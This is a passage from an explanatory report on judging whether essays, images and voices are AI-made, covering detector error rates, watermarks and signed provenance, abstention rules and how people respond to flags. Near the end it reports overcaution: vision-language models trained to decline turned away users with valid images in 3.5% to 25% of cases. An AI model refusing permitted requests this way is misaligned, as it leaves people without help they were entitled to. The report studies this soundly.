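If the second detector has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, this ratio is 0.90 / 0.01 = 90 again. The odds rise from about 4.7 to 426, a probability of 99.8%. If the second detector instead repeats half of the first one's false alarms and confirms 95% of its correct flags, the ratio is 0.95 / 0.5 = 1.9, and the probability rises only to 90%. The second detector's overall false-positive rate could be 1% in both cases, so that figure doesn't show how much its confirmation should raise the probability.

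Here are the results per 10,000 essays for two ways of combining the detectors:

| Rule | AI-made, flagged | Authentic, flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First detector alone | 450 | 95 | 83% |
| Both must flag, independent errors | 405 | 1 | 99.8% |
| Both must flag, half of false alarms shared | 428 | 48 | 90% |
| Either may flag, independent errors | 495 | 189 | 72% |
| Either may flag, half of false alarms shared | 473 | 143 | 77% |

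A teacher who tries detectors until one flags the essay is using the "either" rule, which makes a flag less reliable than one from a single detector. The teacher also has to count the passes. If the detectors' errors are independent, one flag and one pass give a 32% probability that the essay is AI-written. One flag and two passes, the pattern in Orion Newby's case, give just under 5%, which is close to the teacher's starting estimate.

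### Whether detectors make the same mistakes

Early text detectors clearly shared false alarms. Schnell recounts a 2023 test of seven detectors on 91 essays by non-native English writers, in which all seven flagged the same 18 essays. Their average false-positive rate was 61.3%, so if their errors had been independent, we would expect all seven to flag at most three of the essays. The 18 essays had unusually low perplexity, which several of the detectors relied on, so a teacher who consulted all seven would mostly have been repeating the same measurement.

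Newer evidence is more encouraging. Visokay and colleagues, who estimated how much of the web is AI-made, checked whether their two detectors made the same errors. One was Pangram's open model, which learned from labelled examples, and the other was Binoculars, which relies on perplexity. On 1.77 million pages from before 2022, both detectors wrongly flagged the same 5,278 pages, slightly fewer than the 5,422 expected if their errors were independent.

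The detectors' misses did overlap, especially between two detectors from the same company. On a benchmark of AI-written English, Pangram's commercial detector missed about 13% of the texts overall, but 36% of those that Pangram's open model missed and only 4% of those the open model caught. If both detectors judged a text human-written, someone who used the 13% rate to interpret the commercial detector's result would think it nearly three times as strong as evidence as it was. The researchers left the commercial detector out of their estimate because including it would have counted the same evidence twice.

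These results may not hold for essays. The open model's false flags clustered on particular websites, which suggests that page templates triggered many of them, and essays don't have templates. A school can check by running the second detector on old essays that the first one wrongly flags. At a 1% false-positive rate, 3,000 essays from before ChatGPT would yield about 30 false flags. If the second detector also flags 15 of those essays, its agreement adds little evidence. If it flags none, it probably repeats no more than about 10% of the first detector's false alarms, and its flag should raise the odds that an essay is AI-written at least ninefold.

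A good confirming test should go wrong for different reasons from the first test. Such a test is easier to find by looking at something other than the style of the text or image.

### How watermarks and signed records work

A watermark is a hidden pattern that an AI company adds to what its models make. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes the version Google uses for images. After a model makes a picture, a neural network called an encoder makes changes to the pixels that are too small for people to notice. A second network, the decoder, checks a picture for the pattern and produces a score. The system can compare this score with the scores of pictures known to be unmarked, and report a watermark only if very few of them score as high.

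The researchers tested a version that Google offers to partners by watermarking 10,000 photographs and applying 30 common kinds of edit, such as changing the colors or adding noise. With the threshold set to flag 0.1% of unmarked photographs, the decoder found 99.98% of the watermarks. It found 98% after the harshest combinations of edits. The decoders for six of the seven rival watermarks found between 66% and 89% across all the edits, and the best rival decoder found 91%.

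Finding an AI generator's mark in a picture is strong evidence that the picture is AI-made, because an ordinary photograph is very unlikely to contain the mark by chance. If 60% of AI-made pictures carry a readable mark and the checker wrongly finds one in 0.1% of other pictures, a hit has a likelihood ratio of 600. It raises the probability that a picture is AI-made from 5% to 97%.

Content Credentials are cryptographically signed records that a camera or piece of software attaches to the files it produces. The record describes what the camera or software did, and anyone can check who issued it and whether it has been altered since. It can name the model and the time of creation, which a watermark may not, but it is easier to lose. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains that uploads, screenshots, resizing and changes of file format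 can all strip or break it. OpenAI now puts both Content Credentials and a SynthID watermark on its images, since the watermark can survive a screenshot.

### What a hit shows

Detecting a SynthID watermark doesn't necessarily mean that AI invented the scene. Google's *We’re bringing SynthID to Reimagine in Magic Editor* (2025) announced that the company would also mark real photographs that users edit with its AI. The same watermark can therefore appear on an AI-generated image of a riot and on a real photograph of one in which somebody changed the color of the sky.

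Hits can also be wrong. Full Fact (2026) reported in October that Google's checker had labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them denied it. Google then updated the tool. The update suggests Google took the problem seriously, though the denials don't prove the labels were wrong. Anyone planning to accuse a named person over a hit should still look for other evidence first.

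Someone could also forge a watermark to make a real photograph look fake. Gowal and colleagues accept that no watermark can be perfectly secure, and suggest combining it with a database of numerical fingerprints of the pictures a company's models have made. A picture would count as AI-made only if it carried the right mark and matched a stored fingerprint. The two checks tend to fail in different ways, fingerprint searches by producing false matches and watermarks by going missing.

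### Why finding no mark shows little

Suppose a picture is as likely to be AI-made as authentic, and 60% of AI-made pictures carry a mark that the checker can read. Finding no mark rules out that 60% but leaves the other 40%. False hits are rare enough to ignore, so the probability that the picture is AI-made becomes

0.5 × 0.4 / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.2 / 0.7

or about 29%. If only 20% of AI-made pictures carried a readable mark, it would be 44%. If 90% did, it would be 9%.

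The share of AI-generated content with a readable mark depends on which models people use, whether the mark survives and which marks the checker can read. OpenAI's *Content provenance* warns that its checker recognizes only OpenAI's content and can miss even that if the file is old, altered or stripped of its record. According to Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, Gemini could recognize only content made with Google's AI, even after other companies had started to use SynthID. Google's standalone checker, which launched worldwide in October 2026, also covers tools from industry partners, according to Kohli (2026) in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*. Romero (2026), in *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally*, reports that Apple's models will follow "soon".

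As more AI pictures carry watermarks, a missing watermark becomes stronger evidence that a picture wasn't made by AI, but less so if someone made the picture to deceive. A forger can choose a model that adds no watermark, so convincing fakes are probably less likely to have a readable one than AI pictures in general.

Provenance tools help teachers less than they help photo editors. OpenAI began extending its provenance work to text in the European Union in October 2026, but only organizations it approves can use the text check.

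### When a chatbot reports the result

A reliable watermark is of little use if the program that reports it mixes up the results. Schenk's *Warning* describes a fault that the fact-checking site Lead Stories found in Gemini in July 2026. When a user uploaded several files in one chat and asked whether each had a SynthID watermark, Gemini repeated its result for the first file.

Schenk tested this in four separate chats with a real photograph, a real video, an AI image and an AI video. Two chats began with a real item and two with an AI one. In all four, Gemini gave the second file the first file's result, even though an on-screen message indicated that it was contacting the checking tool again. Gemini therefore reported a watermark in real items and none in watermarked AI items. Colleagues reproduced the fault with other files. On July 16, Google told Lead Stories that it had rolled out a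 fix worldwide, and the site's tests appeared to confirm this.

While the fault lasted, only the first result in each chat was usable as evidence about the file being checked. Starting a new chat for each file avoided the problem and is still sensible. Users could have detected the fault by uploading two files of known origin to the same chat, one with a watermark and one without, because Gemini would have given the same result for both.

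Gemini had given inconsistent results before. In January 2026, the White House posted a picture of the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong crying during an arrest. The Intercept's *Google’s AI Detection Tool Can’t Decide* (2026) describes three attempts to check the picture with Gemini. Gemini first reported a SynthID mark, then called the picture "an authentic photograph" without mentioning SynthID, and finally reported that the picture wasn't made with Google's AI. Google couldn't explain the difference.

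The reporters didn't need Gemini to show that the picture was doctored. Less than an hour before the White House post, Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem had posted a version of the same scene in which Levy Armstrong looked calm. Levy Armstrong's lawyer, who was there, confirmed that she hadn't cried, and the White House didn't dispute the alteration. This evidence doesn't show which software changed the picture, but a reader mainly needs to know that the tears were fake.

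### What valid provenance leaves open

A valid signature proves that a particular issuer signed the record and that nobody has changed it since, but, as Schnell notes, it doesn't prove that the recorded history is true or complete. For example, a camera can sign a genuine photograph of a screen showing an AI image. OpenAI tells users to treat a positive result as evidence of one signal, not as a full history of the file, and not to infer from it who made the content.

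A record also doesn't confirm a caption that someone adds later. Full Fact's *Image of crowd doesn’t show last weekend’s Unite the Kingdom march* examines a picture that people said showed a London march on May 16. The picture carried a SynthID mark, and it had been online since at least February. The earlier date would have disproved the caption even if the picture had been an untouched photograph.

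### Looking outside the item

Finding where a picture first appeared is often the best way to check it. An earlier copy can disprove the claimed date or reveal what somebody changed, and other pictures of the same place can confirm or contradict the scene. Full Fact's *AI picture of Saudi tower attack circulates online* (2026) combines this kind of evidence with a watermark check. The viral picture of a badly damaged tower didn't match official images of recent attacks, and OpenAI's checker identified it as made with the company's tools. The two findings support each other well because a fault in the checker wouldn't affect the comparison with official images. Failing to find an earlier copy is much weaker evidence, since new photographs often have none.

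When a phone call from a relative seems suspicious, calling them back on their usual number is a good check, because someone who has cloned their voice rarely controls their phone as well. A number supplied by the caller is no use, because the same criminal may answer it. The Arup employee, who had doubts about a message, made a similar mistake by trusting a video call arranged by the same criminals.

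A teacher can check how a student wrote an essay by looking at notes, drafts and the document's version history. A history with hours of false starts and rewritten paragraphs is good evidence of human work, though a determined student could fake one by slowly retyping an AI essay. A missing history shows little if the student wrote on paper or pasted the text from another program. It is more informative if the teacher told the whole class to keep drafts before the assignment began, which also avoids singling anyone out.

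The same applies outside schools. According to Visokay and colleagues, the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review in October 2026 after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it. The story's author denies using AI. Dated drafts would do more to settle such a dispute than another scan of the published text.

A teacher can also talk to the student. Schnell compares this to Alan Turing's imitation game, in which an interrogator tries to tell a person from a machine by asking questions. The interrogator can choose each question based on the last answer, while a detector has only the finished text. A teacher might ask why the student chose an example, where a quotation came from, or whether the argument still works if one assumption changes. In Schnell's mathematics, the teacher tries to maximize the total variation distance between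 the two possible sets of answers. The best conversation with adaptive questions is at least as informative as any fixed list.

A conversation mostly tests whether a student understands an essay, not whether they wrote it. A student can study an AI-written essay and explain it well, and an honest student can freeze. Schnell also mentions time pressure and verbal fluency, which can bring back the problem of shared errors, since a student writing in a second language may be more likely both to trigger a weak detector and to struggle in an oral exam. Letting such students answer in writing, under supervision and without a tight time limit, would make the evidence fairer and more independent.

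### When another check is worth its cost

Like a detector, a further check is useful only if its result could change what the user does. For example, the school that considers a false accusation as bad as 20 misses accuses a student only if the essay is at least about 95% likely to be AI-made. If a flagged essay is 83% likely to be AI-made, the school won't accuse the student without more evidence, and letting the essay go means an expected 0.83 misses.

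Suppose 60% of students with AI-made essays can't explain them, and neither can 10% of honest students. These numbers are invented, because the true rates depend on the teacher and the questions. A poor explanation raises the probability to 97%, which is above the bar, and a good one lowers it to 68%. Here is what the school gains from this conversation and from a second detector:

| Next step | Probability if the result points to AI | Would the school accuse? | Expected cost, in misses | Saving |
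|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83% | No | 0.83 | |
| Second detector, half of false alarms shared | 90% | No | 0.83 | 0 |
| Conversation | 97% | Yes | 0.68 | 0.15 |
| Second detector, independent errors | 99.8% | Yes | 0.12 | 0.71 |

The detector that shares false alarms doesn't help, even if it is free, because the school wouldn't accuse the student whatever the result. The conversation prevents 0.15 misses. If a miss is as bad as losing two hours of staff time, the conversation is worthwhile as long as the time it takes, plus any harm it does to honest students, amounts to less than about 18 minutes of staff time. An independent detector would be worth far more, but only if someone has shown that its errors are independent on essays like these.

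The school can stop when no remaining check could plausibly move the probability across the threshold for an accusation. If the probability is 68% after a good explanation, only evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 9.5 or more would justify an accusation. A fabricated reference might be that strong, but another opinion about the prose style almost certainly wouldn't be.

It usually makes sense to start with quick checks that don't burden the person under suspicion, such as looking up an essay's references or searching for earlier copies of a photograph.

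## Choosing between a verdict, a probability and no verdict

A detector can call an item AI-made or authentic, report a probability and let the user decide, or decline to answer, which researchers call *abstention*. Abstention prevents some mistakes, but the user still has to grade the essay or decide whether to publish the photograph without a verdict.

### When no verdict is the cheapest answer

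Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out when a classifier should reject a pattern instead of assigning it to a class. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* gives the general form of the rule, which is to abstain when the best available verdict has a higher expected cost than abstaining.

As in the two-way cost rule, let P be the probability that an item is AI-made, C_FP the cost of a false accusation and C_FN the cost of false reassurance. Let C_A be the cost of giving no verdict. Calling the item authentic has an expected cost of P × C_FN, so abstaining is cheaper when P is above C_A / C_FN. Calling it AI-made has an expected cost of (1 − P) × C_FP, so abstaining is cheaper when P is below 1 − C_A / C_FP. The detector should therefore abstain when

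C_A / C_FN < P < 1 − C_A / C_FP

Suppose a false accusation does 100 units of harm, false reassurance does 10 and giving no verdict does 1. The detector should abstain whenever the probability that an item is AI-made is between 10% and 99%. If it had to choose a verdict, it would call items AI-made above 91% and authentic below that. With the option to abstain, it needs stronger evidence for either verdict.

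C_A must include the cost of whatever happens after the detector declines to give a verdict. If a teacher then talks to the student for ten minutes, C_A is the cost of those ten minutes. If the teacher acts on a hunch instead, C_A is the expected cost of acting on that hunch, which may be higher than the expected cost of the withheld verdict. With these error costs, abstaining never has the lowest expected cost once C_A exceeds about 9.1, because the lower probability limit for abstaining is then above the upper one.

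Here is the detector in the running example with costs of 100, 10 and 1. The last column gives the total cost per 10,000 items:

| Base rate | After a flag | After a pass | Items that get a verdict | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91%: no verdict | 1.1%: "authentic" | 90% | 1,990 |
| 50% | 98.9%: no verdict | 9.2%: "authentic" | 55% | 9,550 |
| 90% | 99.9%: "AI-made" | 48%: no verdict | 81% | 2,890 |

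When AI-made items are rare, the detector's results can justify a verdict of "authentic" on unflagged items, but a flag isn't enough to justify a verdict of "AI-made". With these error costs, this reverses at a base rate of about 52%, above which only flagged items can get a verdict. A fixed rule such as "decline after a flag" would therefore withhold verdicts on the wrong items if the base rate changed enough.

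Giving a verdict on every item would cost 10,000 at all three base rates, so abstaining lowers the cost a lot at 10% and 90% but very little at 50%. Using the detector's scores can lower it much more at 50%. If the scores form the two equal bell curves from the earlier threshold comparison, Chow's rule gives a verdict on about 80% of items at that base rate, with 5 false accusations and 40 misses per 10,000 items. The total cost is about 2,900, compared with 9,700 for the best single threshold.

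### The share answered and the error among answers

*Selective classification* is the study of systems that may decline to answer. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) defines such a system as a pair of functions, one that makes a prediction and one that determines whether to release it. Two numbers describe the system's performance: the share of items it answers and its average error on those items. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) traces the study of the trade-off between them to El-Yaniv and Wiener in 2010. According to *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026), a 2017 image-recognition system that answered only for the 60% of images it was most confident about had the right label among its top five guesses for 98% of those images.

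The error rate among answered items can mislead when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. At a 50% base rate, the detector in the running example is wrong on 5.5% of items if it answers all of them. If it follows the table and declines to give a verdict on every item it flags, it is wrong on 9.2% of the items it answers. Abstaining raises the error rate but slightly lowers the total cost, because it removes 50 false accusations at 100 each. A buyer should therefore ask for the share of items answered and the rates of both kinds of error, separately for authentic and AI-made items.

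Chow's rule also assumes that the probabilities are correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule is no longer optimal when they contain errors. It proposes a separate threshold for each class and tests this on remote-sensing images of land. For authenticity, the upper limit is more sensitive to these errors. An estimate of 99.3% is above a 99% limit, but if the true probability is 98%, the risk of a false accusation is 2%, twice what the user allowed.

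A detector's confidence is also least useful on kinds of content it wasn't trained on. Yumlembam, Issac and colleagues (2025), in *Detection of AI Generated Images Using Combined Uncertainty Measures*, trained an image detector on pictures from Stable Diffusion and let it withhold a verdict when its confidence was low. On new Stable Diffusion pictures, this removed 97% of the errors and kept 98.6% of the correct answers. On pictures from two generators it had not been trained on, it removed only 33% of the errors for Midjourney and 9% for VQDM, because the detector confidently classified most of these AI images as natural.

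The researchers also combined several measures of uncertainty into a stricter test for when to answer. On the Midjourney set, half of which was real photographs, this removed 87% of the errors but kept only 52% of the correct answers. From their counts, the detector would have answered about 39% of the images and been wrong on 11% of those. It would have answered about 80% and been wrong on 29% if it had declined based on confidence alone. These generators are several years old, but a detector will always receive images from some new generator before its developers have trained it on that generator's output.

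### What a conformal guarantee covers

*Conformal* methods give a guarantee that doesn't depend on the detector being good. The tester collects m authentic texts and records the detector's score for each. For a new text, the tester counts how many of them score at least as high and computes

p = (1 + count) / (m + 1)

If 4 of the 999 authentic essays score at least as high as the new one, p is 5/1,000, or 0.5%. If the school flags essays only when p is at most 1%, it will falsely flag at most 1% of authentic essays on average. This is because an authentic essay from the same source as the other 999 is equally likely to have any rank among the thousand, so it ranks in the top ten 1% of the time.

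Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2025) applied this to AI text in *Reliably Bounding False Positives*. They found that the plain method kept false positives down but missed most AI-written texts, partly because scores depend on length. They therefore set a separate threshold for each range of lengths.

To let the detector abstain, the tester can do the same with a collection of AI-made texts and list the labels that the score doesn't rule out. The detector gives a verdict only if exactly one label is left. If both are left, the score fits either label. If neither is left, the text is unlike those in either collection, which may mean it came from a new model.

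Janga and Zhan use a simpler rule based on text length. For each length, they estimate the share of AI texts the detector would catch while wrongly flagging at most about 5% of human texts. If that share is clearly below a chosen minimum, the detector returns "insufficient evidence" for every text of that length. With a minimum of 80%, all three of their detectors abstained at every length up to 200 tokens. With a minimum of 50%, only Binoculars gave verdicts, and only at 200 tokens. They estimate that the simplest of the three would need about 1,100 tokens to catch 80% of AI texts.

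This rule does not use the text's score, so the false-positive guarantee still holds for the texts that get a verdict. A rule that withholds verdicts when scores are doubtful can break that guarantee. Suppose a detector falsely flags 1% of all authentic essays. If it then withholds a verdict on half of the authentic essays, none of which it would have flagged, it falsely flags 2% of the rest.

The guarantee has other gaps:

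- It is an average over possible calibration sets. In Janga and Zhan's simulation with 100 human texts and a 1% target, the actual false-positive rate ranged from almost 0% to 3.7%. With 2,000 texts it ranged from 0.6% to 1.4%.
- It applies to the whole mix of texts, not to each kind. In their test on 50-token passages, a threshold set for 5% overall falsely flagged 13.2% of Wikipedia passages and 0.8% of news.
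- Like any cap on false positives, it doesn't ensure that flags are right.

A guarantee about authentic items still holds when prevalence changes, but it can fail when authentic writing itself changes. A larger share of honest essays may then rank near the top of the old collection than the 1% implied by the calculated p-values.

Researchers have tried to fix this by giving more weight to calibration texts that resemble the new ones. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested this fix on four classifiers that screen prompts for harmful content, and it failed without warning on three. The program that calculated the weights separated old texts from new ones perfectly, so it gave every old text the same minimum weight, which is equivalent to not reweighting. Simplifying the data first helped on the one kind of change where Leong measured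 its effect. Recalibrating on recent authentic essays is safer.

### Tools that seldom decline, and tools that decline too often

Most current tools give a verdict on almost everything they are shown. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 image detectors and chat models on 100 images chosen to be hard, 79 of them fake. All but two of the tools returned a verdict on every image, and 24 of the 36 missed more than half of the fakes. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted all 21 real images but caught only 35% of the fakes, so its verdict of "real" was weak evidence that an image was real.

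Giving a model the option to answer "unsure" doesn't ensure that it will use it. *Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) tested people and four vision-language models on photographs of the kind people submit in disputes over damaged goods, along with AI versions, and allowed the answer "unsure". People chose it in 5.4% of their answers, and the models chose it in 0.16% (9 of 5,600).

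None of the models flagged any of the 200 real photographs as AI-made, but on average they identified only 44% of the AI images, and only 6% of those from the best generator. If half of the pictures in a dispute came from that generator, a picture that an average model called real would still have a 48% chance of being AI-made. With the costs above, "no verdict" would have been the right answer for nearly all of these pictures. Higher confidence went with lower accuracy, so the models' confidence didn't help identify which verdicts to trust. Newer models may well do better, but users can't assume that a model will indicate when its verdict is unreliable.

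Developers can train models to decline. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) addresses a more basic failure, in which a model answers a question about an image that is blank or the wrong one. A chat assistant that can't open a link may do this when someone asks whether the linked photograph is real. Training reduced the rate of unsupported answers about blank or wrong images from 45–88% to 3–18%. The models had to be trained on the same question with the right image and with wrong ones, because general training in refusing did not achieve this reduction.

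The training also caused needless refusals. Across four training runs that differed only in their random starting point, the model declined to answer on between 3.5% and 25% of valid images. If 20 out of 1,000 uploads are blank or wrong, the training can prevent at most 20 unsupported answers, while the model will turn away between 34 and 245 users with valid images. That many refusals is acceptable for court exhibits but not for holiday photos.

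Making a model guess can show whether its refusals are needless. *JMed48k* (2026) reports that GPT-5 declined to answer 260 Japanese medical exam questions after researchers removed the figures. When they told it to guess, it got 25% right, barely above the 20% expected by chance, so it had been right to decline. A vendor can test a detector the same way by recording the verdict it would have given on each declined item of known origin.

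Training a model to abstain may also be unnecessary where a simple threshold works. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) finds that the apparent benefit of such training comes mostly from better answers, not from better choices about when to decline. If the threshold is outside the model, a school and a newspaper can also each set their own, based on how much harm each kind of error would do in their setting.

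### When a probability is more useful than a verdict

Any verdict depends on a judgment about how bad each kind of error would be, and that differs between users. Suppose a voice recording has a 30% probability of being a clone. The person in our earlier example who is about to send money to a relative has reason to call back at any probability above 2%. A school deciding whether to accuse a student over a recorded presentation requires 95%. A verdict of "authentic" would mislead the first user and a verdict of "AI-made" would mislead the school, but both can use the probability.

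A probability is therefore the better answer when the detector has no information about the user's error costs, provided that it is calibrated for the population in question. Often it isn't. After the odds correction, a score of 98% calibrated on an even mix of AI-made and human-written essays becomes 72% in a class where 5% of essays are AI-made. If nobody can make that correction, giving a precise-looking number may do more harm than declining to answer.

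*Explicit Abstention Knobs* cites work from 2022 showing that when a system declines to judge some items, the predictions it does release can be poorly calibrated. Vendors of such systems should therefore check the stated probabilities on the answered items as well as on the whole test set.

A verdict is more useful than a probability when someone has already weighed the costs of errors and decided when to act. For example, a bank's fraud team may have decided to delay any transfer requested by a caller whose voice is more than 5% likely to be cloned. Staff then need to know whether to delay a particular transfer, and a probability would only lead them to argue about it.

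### Reporting the strength of the evidence

Often the tester knows the error rates but not the base rate. Forensic scientists are used to this. An expert who compares two voice recordings usually doesn't know the rest of the case, so can't give the probability that the suspect was the speaker. *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025) describes the division of labor that Lindley proposed in 1977, in which the expert reports a likelihood ratio and the judge or jury combines it with the odds they had in mind before hearing it.

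A detector can do the same. The detector in the running example is 90 times as likely to flag an AI-made essay as an authentic one. The teacher, who knows more about the class, supplies the base rate.

The ratio is only as good as the test behind it. *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* (2016) objects that an expert's ratio can differ from the one the decision-maker would reach after studying the same evidence, and asks experts to assess how large the difference could be. Suppose the running detector's 1% false-positive rate comes from 4 false flags in 400 essays. The true rate could be anywhere from about 0.4% to 2.5%, so the ratio could be anywhere from 225 down to 36, even if the sensitivity is exactly 90%. A small table can show both kinds of uncertainty:

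| If this share of similar essays is AI-made | Probability that a flagged essay is AI-made | Range from the uncertain false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 48% | 27% to 69% |
| 1 in 20 | 83% | 65% to 92% |
| 1 in 5 | 96% | 90% to 98% |
| 1 in 2 | 99% | 97% to 99.6% |

A teacher can see from this that a flag isn't enough to justify an accusation if AI use is rare, even without knowing exactly how rare it is.

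A ratio also compares only the two explanations that the expert considered. Malinka, Firc and colleagues (2026), in *Same Speaker, Not Human*, asked a practicing forensic voice examiner to compare recordings with genuine samples of the same people. The ratios compared "same speaker" with "another speaker", so a good clone could also get a ratio in favor of the same speaker. Four genuine recordings had ratios from 3 to 388 in that direction. Two of four full clones made with a 2024 version of ElevenLabs, a commercial voice generator, had ratios of 15 and 33, and the examiner flagged neither as synthetic despite knowing that some recordings were.

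Malinka and colleagues recommend a separate conclusion about whether a recording is synthetic, which should stay "inconclusive" unless someone has tested and calibrated the detector on recordings like those in the case. Their listening test supports allowing that answer. Two examiners who had to label every Czech sentence as genuine or synthetic made 46 errors, and they had rated their certainty as low for 44 of them. One missed most of the ElevenLabs clones, and the other labelled most of the genuine sentences as synthetic. If they had been allowed to abstain, they could have avoided most of these errors, though they would also have given up any correct answers they were equally unsure about.

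### Objections to ratios and to silence

Many people will misread a likelihood ratio. The usual mistake, the prosecutor's fallacy, is to take "90 times as probable if the essay is AI-made" to mean "90 to 1 that the essay is AI-made". At a base rate of 1%, someone who makes this mistake would put the probability that the essay is AI-made at 99%, when it is actually 48%. People can also be too impressed by numbers. *Forensic Statistics and Justice* (2014) concedes that courts are right to be wary of "a false air of authority", since a ratio can rest on very uncertain assumptions.

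These are good reasons not to show most users a bare ratio. The table avoids the fallacy because its rows give the result of the multiplication. Some users won't know which row applies to them, but that doesn't matter if every plausible row leads to the same action. With the suspicious phone call, for example, the person should call back whichever row applies.

The more serious objection is that declining to give a verdict can also hurt people. If a fact-checker declines to say whether a photograph of an atrocity is real, those responsible for the atrocity can present the doubt as proof that the photograph is fake. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) calls this the "liar's dividend", Chesney and Citron's term for the benefit people get from being able to dismiss real evidence as AI-generated. If a humiliating video is fake but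 a platform can't decide whether it is, the platform may leave it online, and the person it depicts remains exposed.

Chow's rule can include these harms if the cost of abstaining depends on the truth. Let it be C_AH for an authentic item and C_AA for an AI-made one. Abstaining is then the cheapest choice when the odds that the item is AI-made are between

C_AH / (C_FN − C_AA) and (C_FP − C_AH) / C_AA

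With both costs set to 1, the range for abstaining is 10% to 99%, as before. If doubt about an authentic item costs 5, the range becomes 36% to 99%, so the fact-checker should call more photographs authentic. If silence about an AI-made item costs 5 instead, the range becomes 17% to 95%, so the platform should be more willing to call a video fake. In both cases the objection is a reason to abstain less often, but not to stop abstaining altogether.

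An abstention can also reveal the result. At a 10% base rate, the detector in the running example gives no verdict exactly when it has flagged an essay, so 91% of the essays with "no verdict" are AI-made. A teacher who works this out will treat "no verdict" as an accusation. The detector should then report the probability, since withholding it doesn't protect anyone. A rule like Janga and Zhan's avoids this problem because it abstains based on length alone, regardless of whether a person or an AI wrote the text.

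Declining to judge an item still leaves useful options. A platform, for example, can hide a video while a person reviews it. Courts can also proceed without certainty about one item of evidence. *Abductive Corroboration* notes that in Scottish criminal cases, a single witness's testimony can't prove a crucial fact without a second, independent source.

### Which answer to give

The first row that fits is the one to use:

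| Situation | Answer |
|---|---|
| The detector couldn't open the item, or received the wrong one | No verdict, and a request for the item |
| Strong evidence from outside the detector settles the question, such as a reliable date before generative AI | A verdict based on that evidence |
| Nobody has measured the error rates on similar items, for example because the text is too short or the language is new to the detector | No verdict, and a suggestion for another check |
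| The error rates are known but the base rate is not, and every plausible base rate leads to the same action | That action, with the reason |
| The error rates are known but the base rate is not, and the action depends on it | The likelihood ratio with its range, or a table of probabilities by base rate |
| The error rates and base rate are known, but the user's costs are not | A calibrated probability |
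| All three are known, and the probability is inside the abstention range | No verdict, and the next check worth making |
| All three are known, and the probability is outside the abstention range | A verdict |

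## Wording the answer and warning about its use

Even when a detector gives the right kind of answer, the user may misread it or act on it too soon. Careful wording may reduce both risks. The most useful experiments on how people respond come from related fields, mainly lie detection, medicine and misinformation.

### How readily people act on a flag

Most people are reluctant to call someone a liar. *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* (von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an algorithm changes this. The researchers had people write one true and one false statement about their weekend plans, then trained a language model to tell the two apart. The model caught 81% of the lies but also flagged 47% of the true statements, so its flags had a likelihood ratio of only 1.7.

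Another 2,040 people each judged one statement and earned 50p if they were right. They knew that half of the statements were lies and that an accusation could cost the writer a bonus. Some had no algorithm, some saw its prediction automatically, and some could buy the prediction for 5p.

| What the judge saw | Share who accused the writer of lying |
|---|---|
| No prediction, because no algorithm was available | 19% |
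| An automatic prediction of "true" | 13% |
| An automatic prediction of "false" | 40% |
| A prediction of "true" that the judge had bought | 6% |
| A prediction of "false" that the judge had bought | 85% |

About a third of the judges who had the choice bought the prediction, and they nearly always followed it. The buyers may not have been more inclined to accuse from the start. In a fourth group, the researchers withheld the prediction from everyone who tried to buy it. Those judges accused the writer 28% of the time, compared with 21% for judges in the same group who hadn't tried to buy it, and the difference could be due to chance.

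Following the flag was sensible in this experiment. Half of the statements were lies, so a flag was right 63% of the time and accusing the writer paid better on average. But if only 5% of the statements had been lies, the same flag would have been right about 8% of the time. A false accusation also cost the writer much more than it cost the judge.

Like these judges, a teacher who pastes an essay into a chat assistant has asked for a prediction about somebody else. The teacher may follow it less readily than the judges did, because von Schenk and colleagues point out that people who get a prediction for free may feel less committed to using it. The judges saw only "true" or "false", with no error rate, so the experiment can't show whether better wording would have made them more careful.

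Expertise only partly protects people from being misled by a wrong result. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms after seeing a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced got 20% right and the most experienced 46%. A teacher who has read thousands of essays could start to see signs of AI in an essay the student wrote after a detector has flagged it.

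### Counts instead of percentages

People make fewer mistakes with base rates when they see counts rather than percentages. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, gave students problems like the one a teacher faces after a flag. The students reasoned correctly 16% of the time when the problems used percentages and 46% of the time when they used counts of people, such as "10 out of every 1,000".

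A report could describe the example detector in percentages, as in "5% of essays are AI-made, and the detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest". The reader would then have to combine three numbers to work out how often a flag is wrong. With counts, the report would say that 50 of every 1,000 essays are AI-made. The detector flags 45 of these and about 10 of the other 950, so about 10 of the roughly 55 flagged essays are not AI-made.

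The benefit of using counts may be smaller than the first experiments suggested. A 2017 meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs found that people solved such problems 4% of the time with probabilities and 24% of the time with counts. Most people got them wrong even with counts, so a detector should give the final count, such as "about 10 of 55", rather than leave the calculation to the reader.

### Warnings that make people doubt real content

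A general warning about fakes can make people trust genuine content less. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022) tested this in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*. People who read a warning about deepfakes were no better at spotting manipulated videos, but were more likely to think the videos they watched were fake, even when they were real. In the terms used for the portrait tests, the warning changed their response bias but not their ability.

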